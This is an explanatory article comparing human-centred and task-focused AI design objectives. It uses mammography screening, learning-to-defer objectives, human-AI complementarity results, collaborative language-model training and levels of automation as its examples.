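# Human-centred AI and task-focused AI: how their design objectives differ

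## The two agendas and where the distinction comes from

Human-centred AI and task-focused AI are two agendas for designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers who follow the human-centred agenda try to help the people who use a system perform better. Engineers who follow the task-focused agenda try to make the machine perform a task as well as possible, and they specify no human role. The two agendas can produce quite different systems for the same job, such as reading screening mammograms.

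A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms. In many programmes two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes a repetitive job of reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, at a time when programmes are short of radiologists. Recent guidelines extend screening to younger and older women, which will add to the load. Programmes also want to miss fewer cancers and call back fewer healthy women for needless tests.

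One possible specification is the most accurate classifier, a program that sorts or scores examinations. The Digital Mammography DREAM challenge, an international crowdsourced competition held in 2016 and 2017, used a specification of this kind. As *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* explains, entrants wrote algorithms that took a woman's screening images and produced a single score, the likelihood that she would be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. In one part of the competition, the algorithms could also use earlier examinations and the risk factors that a radiologist would normally see. The organisers wanted to find out whether an algorithm could match or beat radiologists. Radiologists were therefore the benchmark, and an entrant could meet the specification without deciding who would receive the score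 or what that person would do with it.

Another possible specification is to improve what radiologists detect as much as possible for the time they spend. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) came close to this. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software in that trial sent examinations with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, and it gave the radiologists decision support as they read. The investigators measured cancer detection and radiologists' workload under the whole arrangement, and both improved. Under this specification, a more accurate classifier has value only if it improves those results, so it would add nothing if radiologists ignored its scores or took longer to check them than to read the images.

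A design objective is what designers want a system to achieve, including the measure by which they judge success. Engineers design human-centred AI to be reliable and safe, and to improve the performance of people, who keep control and responsibility. They design task-focused AI for a specific purpose, and specify and score it on the task alone, with no human role in the design objective.

The two agendas differ in their specifications, and the difference is not always visible in the software. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a model that researchers tested both with radiologists and alone. Radiologists using the model found 86% of cancers, compared with 83% without it, and correctly cleared 79% of healthy women, compared with 77%. Their reading time stayed at about two and a half minutes. When tested alone, the model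 outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, although it had no access to earlier mammograms. Only the first test measures how well radiologists and the model perform together, so a team trying to improve on the second result would have no reason to study how radiologists use the model's output.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make some quantity, called the objective function, as large or as small as possible. For a mammogram classifier, this might be the total penalty over thousands of past examinations, with heavy penalties for low scores on women who had cancer and high scores on women who did not. The objective function is close to the design objective in a purely task-focused project, but the two may differ greatly in a human-centred one. Engineers on a human-centred project can train the classifier with the same penalty, then choose the cut-off scores, the display and the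 division of readings by their effect on what radiologists achieve.

Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Augmentation means that AI helps a person do a task better. A system can do both, so this distinction is not the same as the one between task-focused and human-centred AI. In MASAI, most examinations had one human reading instead of two, which is a kind of automation, and AI helped the radiologists who did the remaining readings. A human-centred system can automate a good deal, provided that its designers judge the automation by what it does for the people who remain responsible.

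### From man-computer symbiosis to human-centred AI

The distinction is older than the terms now used for it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, evaluate the results and handle the very rare situations for which no program existed. Computers would do the routine work of preparing for a decision.

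His evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, from which he concluded that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once had to compare six experiments on speech intelligibility that each used a different measure of noise. He spent several hours calculating to make the data comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He acknowledged that a sample of one was inadequate, but the observation gave the partnership a clear rationale, since a machine that took over the calculating and plotting would leave the person more time for judgement.

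Licklider contrasted this partnership with "humanly extended machines", which designers had tried and failed to make fully automatic. Their operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. The people in such a system, he wrote, "are there more to help than to be helped". He also granted that any man-made system is in one sense meant to help somebody, even if only somebody outside it, so his distinction concerned the operator within the system. It applies fairly well to mammography, where a classifier built for accuracy alone serves the woman who comes for screening, but its specification leaves out the radiologist.

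Licklider conceded that machines alone might come to dominate thinking in the distant future. Programs of the time could already prove theorems and play chess, and one solved plane geometry problems at about the speed of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar errors. He defended symbiosis as the most productive arrangement for the interim, which he put at 15 years of use but said might be "10 or 500". His case rested on performance, so it no longer applies where a machine alone performs better than the partnership, and anyone who still wants a human role there needs another reason for it.

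The programs that impressed him came from a different tradition, which aimed to build machines that match people. The magazine Research Features describes this tradition as a science that tried to emulate human behaviour and an engineering practice that tried to replace human performance, with translation, image generation and chess among its typical applications. It reports that developers of human-centred AI instead measure success by users' performance and satisfaction. The summary is simplified, and the magazine is sympathetic to the human-centred side, but the habit of comparing machines with people is real. The organisers of the DREAM challenge, for example, took radiologists as the standard to meet or beat.

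Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who founded its Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory, has opposed that ambition for decades. In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, for Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls his public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes favoured "software agents" that would take the initiative because they knew a user's interests. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control. He presents the disagreement as part of a larger clash between rationalists, who value algorithms for their elegance and measure them by their efficiency, and empiricists, who watch people at work. This is rather too neat as intellectual history. By Shneiderman's own account, Maes's agents were supposed to serve the user, so both thought users mattered and they disagreed about who should be in control.

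Shneiderman (2020) published the founding statement of the current human-centred AI agenda, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, in February of that year. The paper set the aim of building systems that are "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy", raise human performance, and support people's mastery, creativity and responsibility. Shneiderman tied reliability to technical methods such as audit trails and benchmark tests, safety to the way managers run an organisation, and trustworthiness to independent oversight. He also used a two-dimensional framework to argue that designers can increase automation without reducing human control.

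Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces the term through Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which he dates to 2018, and his own 2019 framework, which combined technology, human factors and ethics. He now describes human-centred AI as a complement to technology-centred AI, and warns that a team that attends to human needs but neglects the technology will produce little that is new or usable at scale. Unlike Shneiderman, who rejects the idea of computers as teammates, Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator so long as people lead and keep the final authority.

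### Emulation and application

Shneiderman has also divided AI research by its goals, and readers often take that division for the one between task-focused and human-centred AI. As Xu summarises it, one goal is human emulation, which means reproducing human perception, thought and movement to build systems that do tasks as well as people or better. The other is useful applications, which means developing practical products that enhance people's abilities while preserving human oversight. Shneiderman pairs designs from the first goal with designs from the second: an intelligent agent with a powerful tool, a simulated teammate with a remotely operated device, an autonomous system with one that a person supervises, and a humanoid robot with an appliance.

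These pairs mix the question of whether a system should imitate people with the question of whether it should act without supervision. The answer to one does not settle the other. A mammogram classifier does not need to reason like a radiologist, or resemble one in any way, to do the job without one. An airbag does not imitate anyone either, and it inflates in a crash without any human decision. Shneiderman cites airbags and pacemakers as cases in which there is no time for human intervention, and he accepts such designs if engineers test them extensively and monitor them in use. They are useful applications in the ordinary sense, but they fit awkwardly under his application goal because he defines that goal to include human oversight.

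A designer may also give a system a humanlike voice or manner and still leave every decision to the user. Xu reads Shneiderman as allowing social robots and the language of teamwork, provided that people remain the final authority. Whether a system imitates people is therefore a poor test of which agenda it follows. A better test is whether the specification would let the designers declare success without knowing anything about how people performed with the system.

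### Narrow and general systems

Another source of confusion is the distinction between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general-purpose AI, which does many. Both mammography specifications call for narrow software, but only the one for the most accurate classifier is task-focused.

General-purpose models can also fall on either side, depending on how they are used. A writer may draft with a large language model, a system that generates text from patterns in its training data, and accept, change or discard each sentence. A company may run the same model as an agent, which plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, and score it only on the share of jobs it completes. The "specific purpose" in the definition of task-focused AI is then the job the company specifies, even if the model could do many others. The purpose is harder to specify for a model with many uses, because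 each job needs its own measure of success.

### Two senses of "human-centred"

In *Human-centricity in AI governance*, Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues (2023) distinguish the design sense of "human-centred" from its policy sense. Designers use the word for work that starts from people's actual abilities and needs and aims to improve their performance and their interaction with the technology. Governments use it more broadly, to cover both ethical principles and human rights. The European Union's ethics guidelines, for instance, connect human-centric AI with the common good, human welfare and freedom, and respect for fundamental rights.

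The definition of human-centred AI given earlier uses the term in its design sense, and a system can meet that definition but fail the policy one, or the reverse. Software that reads mammograms without a radiologist might protect women's data and work equally well for every group of patients, which would meet much of what a policymaker asks for. Conversely, a tool that helps a police officer pick faces out of a crowd may improve the officer's performance and keep the officer fully in control while threatening the rights of the people in the crowd. Sigfrids and colleagues similarly criticise the design tradition for treating people as users and so overlooking citizens who are affected by a system but never use it. They also find that policy documents use the term too vaguely to guide practice.

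Practitioners do not agree on what "human-centred" means either. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (Pyae, 2025) reviewed 81 definitions of human-centred AI, reduced them to 26 attributes with the help of experts, and asked 120 people who work with AI to rate each attribute from 1 to 7. "Human values", which covers fairness, transparency and privacy, had the highest average, 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, at the bottom of the second of four tiers, and opinion on it was more divided. The gap is about half a point, and Pyae recruited participants through email, social media and messaging services, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The results still suggest that a developer who calls a product human-centred may be promising fairness or privacy, so a buyer who wants control should check for it separately.

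### What a task-focused specification leaves out

Few engineers would say they oppose human-centred AI, and "task-focused" describes specifications more than people. Engineers building an accurate mammogram classifier presumably want fewer women to die of breast cancer. The DREAM study itself went on to evaluate algorithms in combination with radiologists. A team may leave the radiologist out of a specification because it believes the radiologist is unnecessary, but it may equally do so because another team is working out how a clinic should use the classifier. It may also do so for convenience, since scoring a classifier on stored images is far easier than observing radiologists at work.

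The omission has consequences whatever the motive. A recent example comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts generated by its AI, together with supporting proof material. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, take the release as a sign that AI can increasingly produce and check results without needing human understanding along the way. A correct proof meets a specification that requires only correctness, even if no mathematician learns anything from it. Zhu and colleagues propose that engineers who care about understanding include it in the requirements from the start and state who should understand what, and why.

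## What is optimised: the machine's score or the joint result

A formula for the most accurate mammogram classifier can leave out the radiologists, but a formula for the best result from radiologists and software together must also count the radiologists' decisions. Engineers who use a joint formula have to know how often the person is right, on which cases, and how much time or money it takes to consult them. Most of the difficulties with joint objectives arise because these things are hard to find out.

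### Two objective functions

The task-focused objective is:

min E[loss(m(x), y)]

Here x is the information about one case, such as the images from one examination, and y is the correct answer. The model is m, and m(x) is its answer. The loss is the penalty for that answer; in the simplest version, it is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. E is the expected value, the average over all the cases the system will handle, which engineers estimate from past cases. "Min" means that training searches for the model with the lowest average penalty. With penalties of 0 and 1, that average is the error rate.

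Deferral is a system's handing of a case to a person instead of deciding it. The deferral objective is:

min E[(1 − r(x)) loss(m(x), y) + r(x)(loss(h(x), y) + c)]

The routing rule r(x) equals 0 if the machine decides the case and 1 if the case goes to the person, so only one of the two terms counts for any case. The person's decision is h(x), although the person may know things about the case that x leaves out. The penalty for asking the person is c, in the same units as the loss. If a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, then c = 0.1 means that ten requests for help are as bad as one mistake. Training sets m and r but cannot change h, because engineers can record a radiologist's decisions but cannot adjust her as they would a model.

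This approach goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which called it "learning to defer". Researchers had long studied models that decline to answer when they are unsure, with a fixed penalty for each refusal. The paper showed that this older method is a special case of deferral, in which the person does equally well on every case. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. A model trained the older way would pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

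*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best routing rule when a correct answer has a penalty of 0 and a wrong one a penalty of 1. The model should give its most probable answer unless the person's chance of being right is at least as high as that answer's probability, in which case it should hand the case over. If asking the person adds a penalty c, the person's chance must be higher by at least c. In experiments in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), setting this penalty below 0.05 led the system to hand every case to the person.

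### Training the model and the routing rule together

Training software cannot easily minimise a count of errors, because a small change in a model's internal numbers usually leaves the count as it was. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smoother quantity. Their model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for deferral, and it converts the outputs into shares that add up to 1. The penalty for a training case is:

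−log(share on the correct answer) − u log(share on deferral)

where u is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 otherwise. The model lowers its penalty by moving weight to deferral only on cases that the person tends to get right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this penalty leads to the same decisions as the best rule.

Under their solution, the best classifier for the deferral objective is also the best classifier for the task-focused one, since both give the most probable answer in every case. Advocates of joint training do not always stress this. A team with unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity could train for accuracy alone, add a routing rule afterwards and lose nothing. The argument for training the classifier and the routing rule together therefore depends on data and models being limited, as they always are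 to some degree in real projects.

Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and a model that can only separate answers with a straight line. The person classifies the larger group perfectly. A model trained on its own tries to fit one line to both groups and separates neither. A jointly trained model can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one. In 200 simulated trials of a similar set-up, the joint method was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than a method that trained the classifier separately and then compared its confidence with the person's. The advantage appeared only when training ignored the cases that the person got right; otherwise, the two methods performed alike.

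They also tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and ships, with an average annotator simulated from real people's labels. The annotator alone was right on 95.2% of the images. With joint training, the model and annotator together were right on 96.3%, and the model decided just over half of the images, with 99.2% accuracy. With separate training, the pair were right on 95.1%, about the same as the annotator alone, and the model decided about 79% of the images. Compared with separate training, joint training therefore raised accuracy by about one percentage point and more than doubled the annotator's share of the images, from about 21% to 48%.

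Madras and colleagues tested a less reliable partner. They used records of criminal defendants in the United States to predict reoffending. They simulated a decision-maker who had extra information, but reversed the decision-maker's decisions about younger defendants 30% of the time. The best deferring systems were more accurate than either the decision-maker or a model alone. These systems deferred to the decision-maker more often for older defendants than for younger ones. Madras and colleagues used simulation because real decision data were difficult to obtain and evaluate, so the result demonstrates the method but doesn't show how any judge would perform with it.

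A person and a machine can produce a worse result together than either does alone. In an experiment on detecting hate speech, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each decision-maker wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated person. When the separately trained method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 0.449. A team that audited the classifier and the person separately would have missed this increase.

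### One thousand cases

A less accurate model can produce a better joint result. For example, Model A is right on 92% of every kind of case. Model B is right on 98% of 800 cases but only 58% of the other 200, which it flags as doubtful. A person is right on 85% of both groups.

| | 800 ordinary cases | 200 flagged cases | Correct alone | Correct with 200 handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 92% | 920 | 906 |
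| Model B | 98% | 58% | 900 | 954 |
| Person | 85% | 85% | 850 | – |

The task-focused objective favours A, which gets 920 cases right against 900 for B. If each model hands 200 cases to the person, the person gets 170 of them right. A gets 736 of its remaining 800 right, for a total of 906. This is lower than A's score alone because the person is right on 85% of the handed-over cases, while A would have been right on 92%. B gets 784 of its remaining 800 right, for a total of 954. B and the person together therefore score higher than either model alone or the person alone, which is complementarity in the strict sense.

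The advantage depends on p, the person's accuracy on the flagged cases. Together, B and the person get 784 + 200p cases right, which exceeds the 920 that A gets alone only if p is above 68%. The person improves on B's own result once p exceeds 58%. If p is between 58% and 68%, a trial comparing B with and without the person would show that the person helped, although the organisation would do better to buy A and use it alone.

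The person's overall accuracy is not a reliable guide to p, because cases that are hard for a machine may also be hard for people. Suppose the person is right on 60% of the flagged cases and about 91% of the others. Their overall accuracy is still 85%, but B and the person together now get 904 right, fewer than A alone.

The comparison also depends on the penalty for asking the person. When the person is 85% accurate, the joint system makes 46 mistakes and asks 200 times, while A makes 80 mistakes and never asks. The joint system has the lower total penalty only if the penalty for asking once is less than 0.17 of the penalty for a mistake. Radiologists' time is scarce in many screening programmes, so the penalty for asking could be higher than that, even where the joint system finds more cancers.

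The example also assumes that the engineers must choose between A and B. A model that was right on 98% of the ordinary cases and 92% of the flagged ones would get 968 right on its own, more than any of the others. Whether such a model can be built depends on data and technology, and may change from year to year.

### When a person should accept advice

Under the deferral objective, software decides who handles a case. But in many workplaces, the person sees every recommendation and decides whether to use it. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) worked out how a rational person should make that decision, and whether engineers should account for it when training models.

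In their set-up a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs b points. The person can accept the recommendation at no cost, or solve the case independently at a cost of k points in time and effort. A person who solves a case is right with probability a. If the model's confidence in its recommendation is p, and that confidence is accurate, then the expected scores are:

Accept: p − (1 − p)b = (1 + b)p − b

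Solve: a − (1 − a)b − k = (1 + b)a − b − k

Accepting is better when (1 + b)p is greater than (1 + b)a − k. Dividing both sides by 1 + b shows that the person should accept when the confidence exceeds a − k/(1 + b).

With k = 0.5 and b = 1, a person who is always right should accept advice when the AI's confidence is above 75%. If the penalty for a mistake, b, is 5 points instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 92%, because being wrong is now much worse than having to check. The threshold is lower for a less accurate person.

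This is the deferral rule in another form. A right decision scores 1 + b points more than a wrong one, so k/(1 + b) is the cost of effort measured in mistakes, as c is in the deferral objective. In both arrangements, the person should take the case when the machine's chance of being right is lower than the person's by more than the cost of asking. The arrangements differ in whether the software or the person applies this rule.

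In the 1,000-case example, let k be 0.2 and b be 1. A person who is right 85% of the time then has a threshold of 75%. With A, the person would accept every recommendation and score 840 points. With B, the person would accept the 800 confident recommendations, solve the 200 doubtful cases and score 868 points after subtracting the points for effort.

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's expected score and compared them with models trained for accuracy, as is usual. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered German credit applications, American credit risk, reoffending, and deaths in hospital. They tried a linear model and a small neural network on each. The person was simulated throughout and followed the acceptance rule exactly. The main comparison assumed that the person was always right and set k = 0.5 and b = 1.

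The expected score rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. The largest gain was for the linear model on an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea. Its expected score rose by about 0.10 from 0.524, while its accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points from 85.8%. On the hospital data, the same kind of model gained 0.066 and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. The retrained models were generally less accurate on doubtful cases, which the person would solve anyway, and made more high-confidence predictions.

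When scored on the points the team actually earned, however, the new models did worse in 9 of the 12 combinations, including all 8 that used real data. The two measures differ because the expected score depends on the model's confidence. With b = 1, a correct recommendation that the person accepts at 80% confidence adds 0.6 to the expected score, but earns a full point in practice. A model can therefore raise its expected score by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. To check whether the training procedure caused the mismatch, Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively through linear models on simplified data, and the mismatch remained. They report both measures and defend the expected score as the proper guide to decisions under uncertainty. That defence is partly convincing, but a hospital would also want to see the earned score rise.

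The conclusion from the credit-risk data depends on how the team's performance is measured. The ordinary linear model was about 73% accurate, and the team's expected score with it was 0.487. The person working alone would score 0.5, so training for the expected score produced a model that was always uncertain and left every case to the person. With the ordinary model, however, the team actually scored 0.575 per case. One must therefore accept the expected score as the measure for this result to support the general claim that an accurate model can be a poor teammate.

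The size of the benefit varied with the person's accuracy and the penalty for a mistake. On the credit-risk data, retraining added 0.133 to the expected score when the person was right 80% of the time, and 0.013 when the person was always right. On the hospital data, the gain disappeared when the penalty for a mistake was 5 points. Bansal and colleagues concluded that AI advice may not be worth providing where the penalty for a mistake is very high and people are accurate enough.

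### What these objectives assume about people

Both the deferral objective and the acceptance rule usually treat a person's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) collects evidence that it changes. In a mammography workshop it cites, the specificity of 197 radiologists (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the person's accuracy on the flagged cases in the 1,000-case example fell by the same 11 percentage points, B with the person would get 932 cases right instead of 954, and the lead over A alone would shrink from 34 cases to 12.

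Mou and colleagues make the routing rule depend on time as well as on the case. One version learns a separate rule for each point in a working session. Another uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, and takes into account whether the person's last checked decision was right. Both versions were more accurate than ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though again with simulated people. The system gets feedback on how the person is doing only from cases it has handed over, and only once the right answer is known, which in breast screening can take months or years.

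A model's confidence may be wrong too. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose model B reported 90% confidence on the 200 cases where it is right only 58% of the time. A person with a threshold of 75% would accept all of them, and the team would get 900 right instead of 954. This can happen even if the model was well calibrated in testing, since the patients or the equipment may change afterwards. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that accepting confident advice without thought can be dangerous in real settings. They also assume that people follow the rule, but automation bias may lead a real user to accept advice below the threshold.

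Unlike ordinary training, training for deferral also needs a record of what the person would have decided on the training cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that standard training with several experts requires every expert's answer on every example, even though deferral is meant to reduce the use of experts. It proposes consulting only some of them on each example. In their photograph experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had people's labels for only a few thousand images, so they trained a small model to predict when the annotator would err and used its predictions to fill in the rest. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, on the grounds that people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooled data may still predict a particular radiologist's decisions poorly, especially if she is unusually good or tired.

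Another assumption, that either the person or the machine should decide each case, fails when neither has enough information alone. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when two clues agree, and the machine sees one clue and the person the other. Each can only guess, so accuracy stays at 50% however the cases are divided between them, but combining the clues gives the answer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses an example like this to argue for systems that ask a person for information and combine it with their own, instead of handing the person the whole case.

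People may find it hard to trust a model that complements them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) compares two aims, agreeing with people in one set of cases and answering correctly in another set where people need help. It proves that under fairly ordinary conditions, including imperfect human accuracy, no single model can be the best at both, and it proposes using more than one model.

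### No free lunch

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for combining a person's judgement with a machine's is safe without this data, even if both state honest, calibrated probabilities. That includes averaging the two probabilities and following whichever is more confident.

Their theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the participants' calibrated probabilities into one answer to a yes-or-no question. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate participant, a far lower standard than complementarity. They call a rule non-collaborative if it always follows the same participant, except possibly when another is completely certain. They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative, so any rule that really uses both judgements will, in some situations, be less accurate than either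 participant alone.

A small example, built the way Peng and colleagues build theirs, shows how this happens. There are 120 cases, and the correct answer is "yes" for 30 of them. The person knows that 70 of the others are "no" but cannot tell the remaining 20 from the 30 "yes" cases. The person therefore gives all 50 a 60% probability of "yes", which is calibrated because 30 of the 50 are "yes". The machine gives those 20 "no" cases a probability of 0% but cannot separate the 30 "yes" cases from the other 70, so it gives all 100 a probability of 30%, which is also calibrated.

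On the 30 positive cases, the person gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and the machine gives "no" a probability of 70%. The average probability of "yes" is 45%, so averaging and following the more confident participant both give "no" and are wrong on all 30. Across the first 120 cases, the person alone would have been wrong on 20 and the machine alone on 30. With another 120 cases in which the roles are reversed, the person and the machine each make 50 mistakes over all 240, while either way of combining them makes 60.

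Each participant's probabilities are accurate on average, but not once the other's opinion is known. When the person gives 60% and the machine gives 30%, the answer is always "yes". Anyone with records of both sets of judgements and the outcomes could see this and get all 240 cases right. Peng and colleagues conclude more generally that knowing how good each participant is is not enough, and that a safe combination needs either data on how their judgements and errors are related or a guarantee that their errors are independent. Learning to defer is one way of using such data. It needs many records of people's decisions, and the theorem explains why this is hard to avoid.

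The theorem leaves one safe form of collaboration, in which one fixed participant makes the decisions and the other overrides them only when completely certain. High confidence is not enough, because a probability of 95% may be badly wrong in the cases where the two disagree. Real models and people can seldom justify complete certainty, but the arrangement resembles one in which a person steps in only to correct obvious errors.

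This worst-case result shows that every collaborative rule does badly in some situation, but not how common such situations are. It also depends on scoring answers as either right or wrong. Under a squared penalty, which grades probabilities by how far they are from the truth, averaging is never worse than the least accurate participant.

Later work tries to identify when combining human and machine judgements improves the result. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a critical level of correlation between the person's errors and the machine's, above which no way of combining their judgements beats the better of the two. Below that level, the possible gain depends on how well the participants can tell their correct judgements from their incorrect ones. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examined real forecasting questions and found that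 current models do not naturally make the pattern of errors that complementarity requires. Prompts meant to make the models err differently from people had little effect. If that finding holds more widely, engineers who want complementarity will have to train models for it.

### Training on the outcome of a whole conversation

Deferral suits decisions with a fixed list of answers, but people who write a document or a program with a language model exchange many messages with it and often start without a clear idea of what they want. Developers commonly train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. The reward usually applies only to the next reply, so a complete draft based on guesses may score better than a question, even if the question would have saved the user an hour.

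Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward so that a reply earns credit for what happens later in the conversation. Their procedure takes a conversation and a candidate reply, simulates several ways in which the conversation might continue, scores each, and averages the scores. In symbols:

reward for a reply = E[R(conversation so far, reply, simulated continuation)]

The score R has three parts. The first is success at the task, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. The second is a deduction for length, which stands for the user's reading and writing effort. The third is another language model's rating of how engaging and interactive the conversation was. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation needed.

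Real people could not supply so many continuations, so Wu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, play the user. This simulated user has the same role as the record of human decisions in the deferral objective. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the untrained model, both with and without a prompt to ask questions. The table compares the prompted model with one of the trained versions, which learned from pairs of better and worse replies during live simulations.

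| Task | Measure of success | Success: prompted → trained | Interactivity (0–100): prompted → trained | Thousands of tokens: prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document writing | Similarity to the target article | 35.0 → 36.8 | 62 → 92 | 2.18 → 2.00 |
| Programming | Programs that pass the tests | 11.0% → 13.0% | 34 → 52 | 1.51 → 1.31 |
| Mathematics | Correct solutions | 12.5% → 16.5% | 46 → 60 | 2.90 → 2.37 |

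Wu and colleagues report that this trained version's task performance was on average 18.5% higher than the prompted model's across the three tasks. That gain is relative to low starting scores, and the trained model still failed five times out of six in mathematics. Interactivity rose much more, but this is less impressive than it looks because training rewarded ratings of interactivity.

In a test on questions labelled as clear or ambiguous, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90.4% for the untrained model. Training a model to collaborate may therefore also make it more likely to ask for clarification when the user has already been clear.

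Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut their time by 10.4%. Some users praised its questions for making them think of things they had missed, while others complained that it asked for information they had already given. The participants rated the quality of their own documents, so the study is better evidence of their experience with the assistants than of how good the documents were.

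The simulated user is the weakest part of this design. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained several copies of a small model with the same reward for whole conversations and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, the common method and the one Wu and colleagues chose. Another was the same language model after further training on real users' messages from a large collection of chatbot conversations.

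In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with the simulator based on real users won 58.1%. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to role-played users being too cooperative and predictable, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. On a test built from real users' requests, using a larger role-playing model did not clearly improve the assistant, whereas using a larger simulator based on real users raised its win rate over the untrained one from 68.4% to 75.0%.

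This experiment differed from CollabLLM's in its models, tasks and reward details, and people in the CollabLLM study did prefer the trained assistant. Still, it is a good reason to discount results from simulated users alone. Suh and colleagues also found that the benefits were concentrated in open-ended work such as creative writing. In mathematics and programming, the choice of simulator made no significant difference, probably because success there depends mostly on whether the model can solve the problem.

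Other recent projects also use simulators that learn from real people. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on human conversations and then on tasks that reward realistic imitation. The simulator then plays the user while an agent learns. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains the simulator to produce the user's unspoken reactions and a rating for each reply, which developers can use as the reward. This gives the assistant much more detailed feedback than a single score at the end. But the same simulator supplies both the user's behaviour and the ratings, so if it misjudges what people want, training will reproduce the error in the assistant.

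## How control is divided between person and machine

The routing rule in a deferral system assigns each case entirely to the person or the machine. In a car or an aircraft, both usually work on the same task at the same time, so engineers have to divide control within the task. For decades they have described that division with scales that run from manual operation to full automation. Shneiderman's framework is largely a critique of those scales.

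### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects there. An operator could guide such a robot's arm movement by movement, or tell a computer to take a nut off a bolt and watch it work. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels cover the range between a computer that gives no help and one that leaves the person out:

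| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action without help. |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few. |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. |
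| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person. |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked. |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person. |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person. |

At Level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, but at Level 6 it acts unless the person stops it, so a distracted person can lose the chance to decide. From Level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only afterwards, if at all.

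Each level sets how much authority the person keeps over a decision, so on this scale more automation means less human control by definition. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each stage, so a single number from 1 to 10 cannot describe a system whose levels differ between stages. In the MASAI trial, for example, software did much of the analysis and allocated the readings, while the radiologists decided whether to call a woman back.

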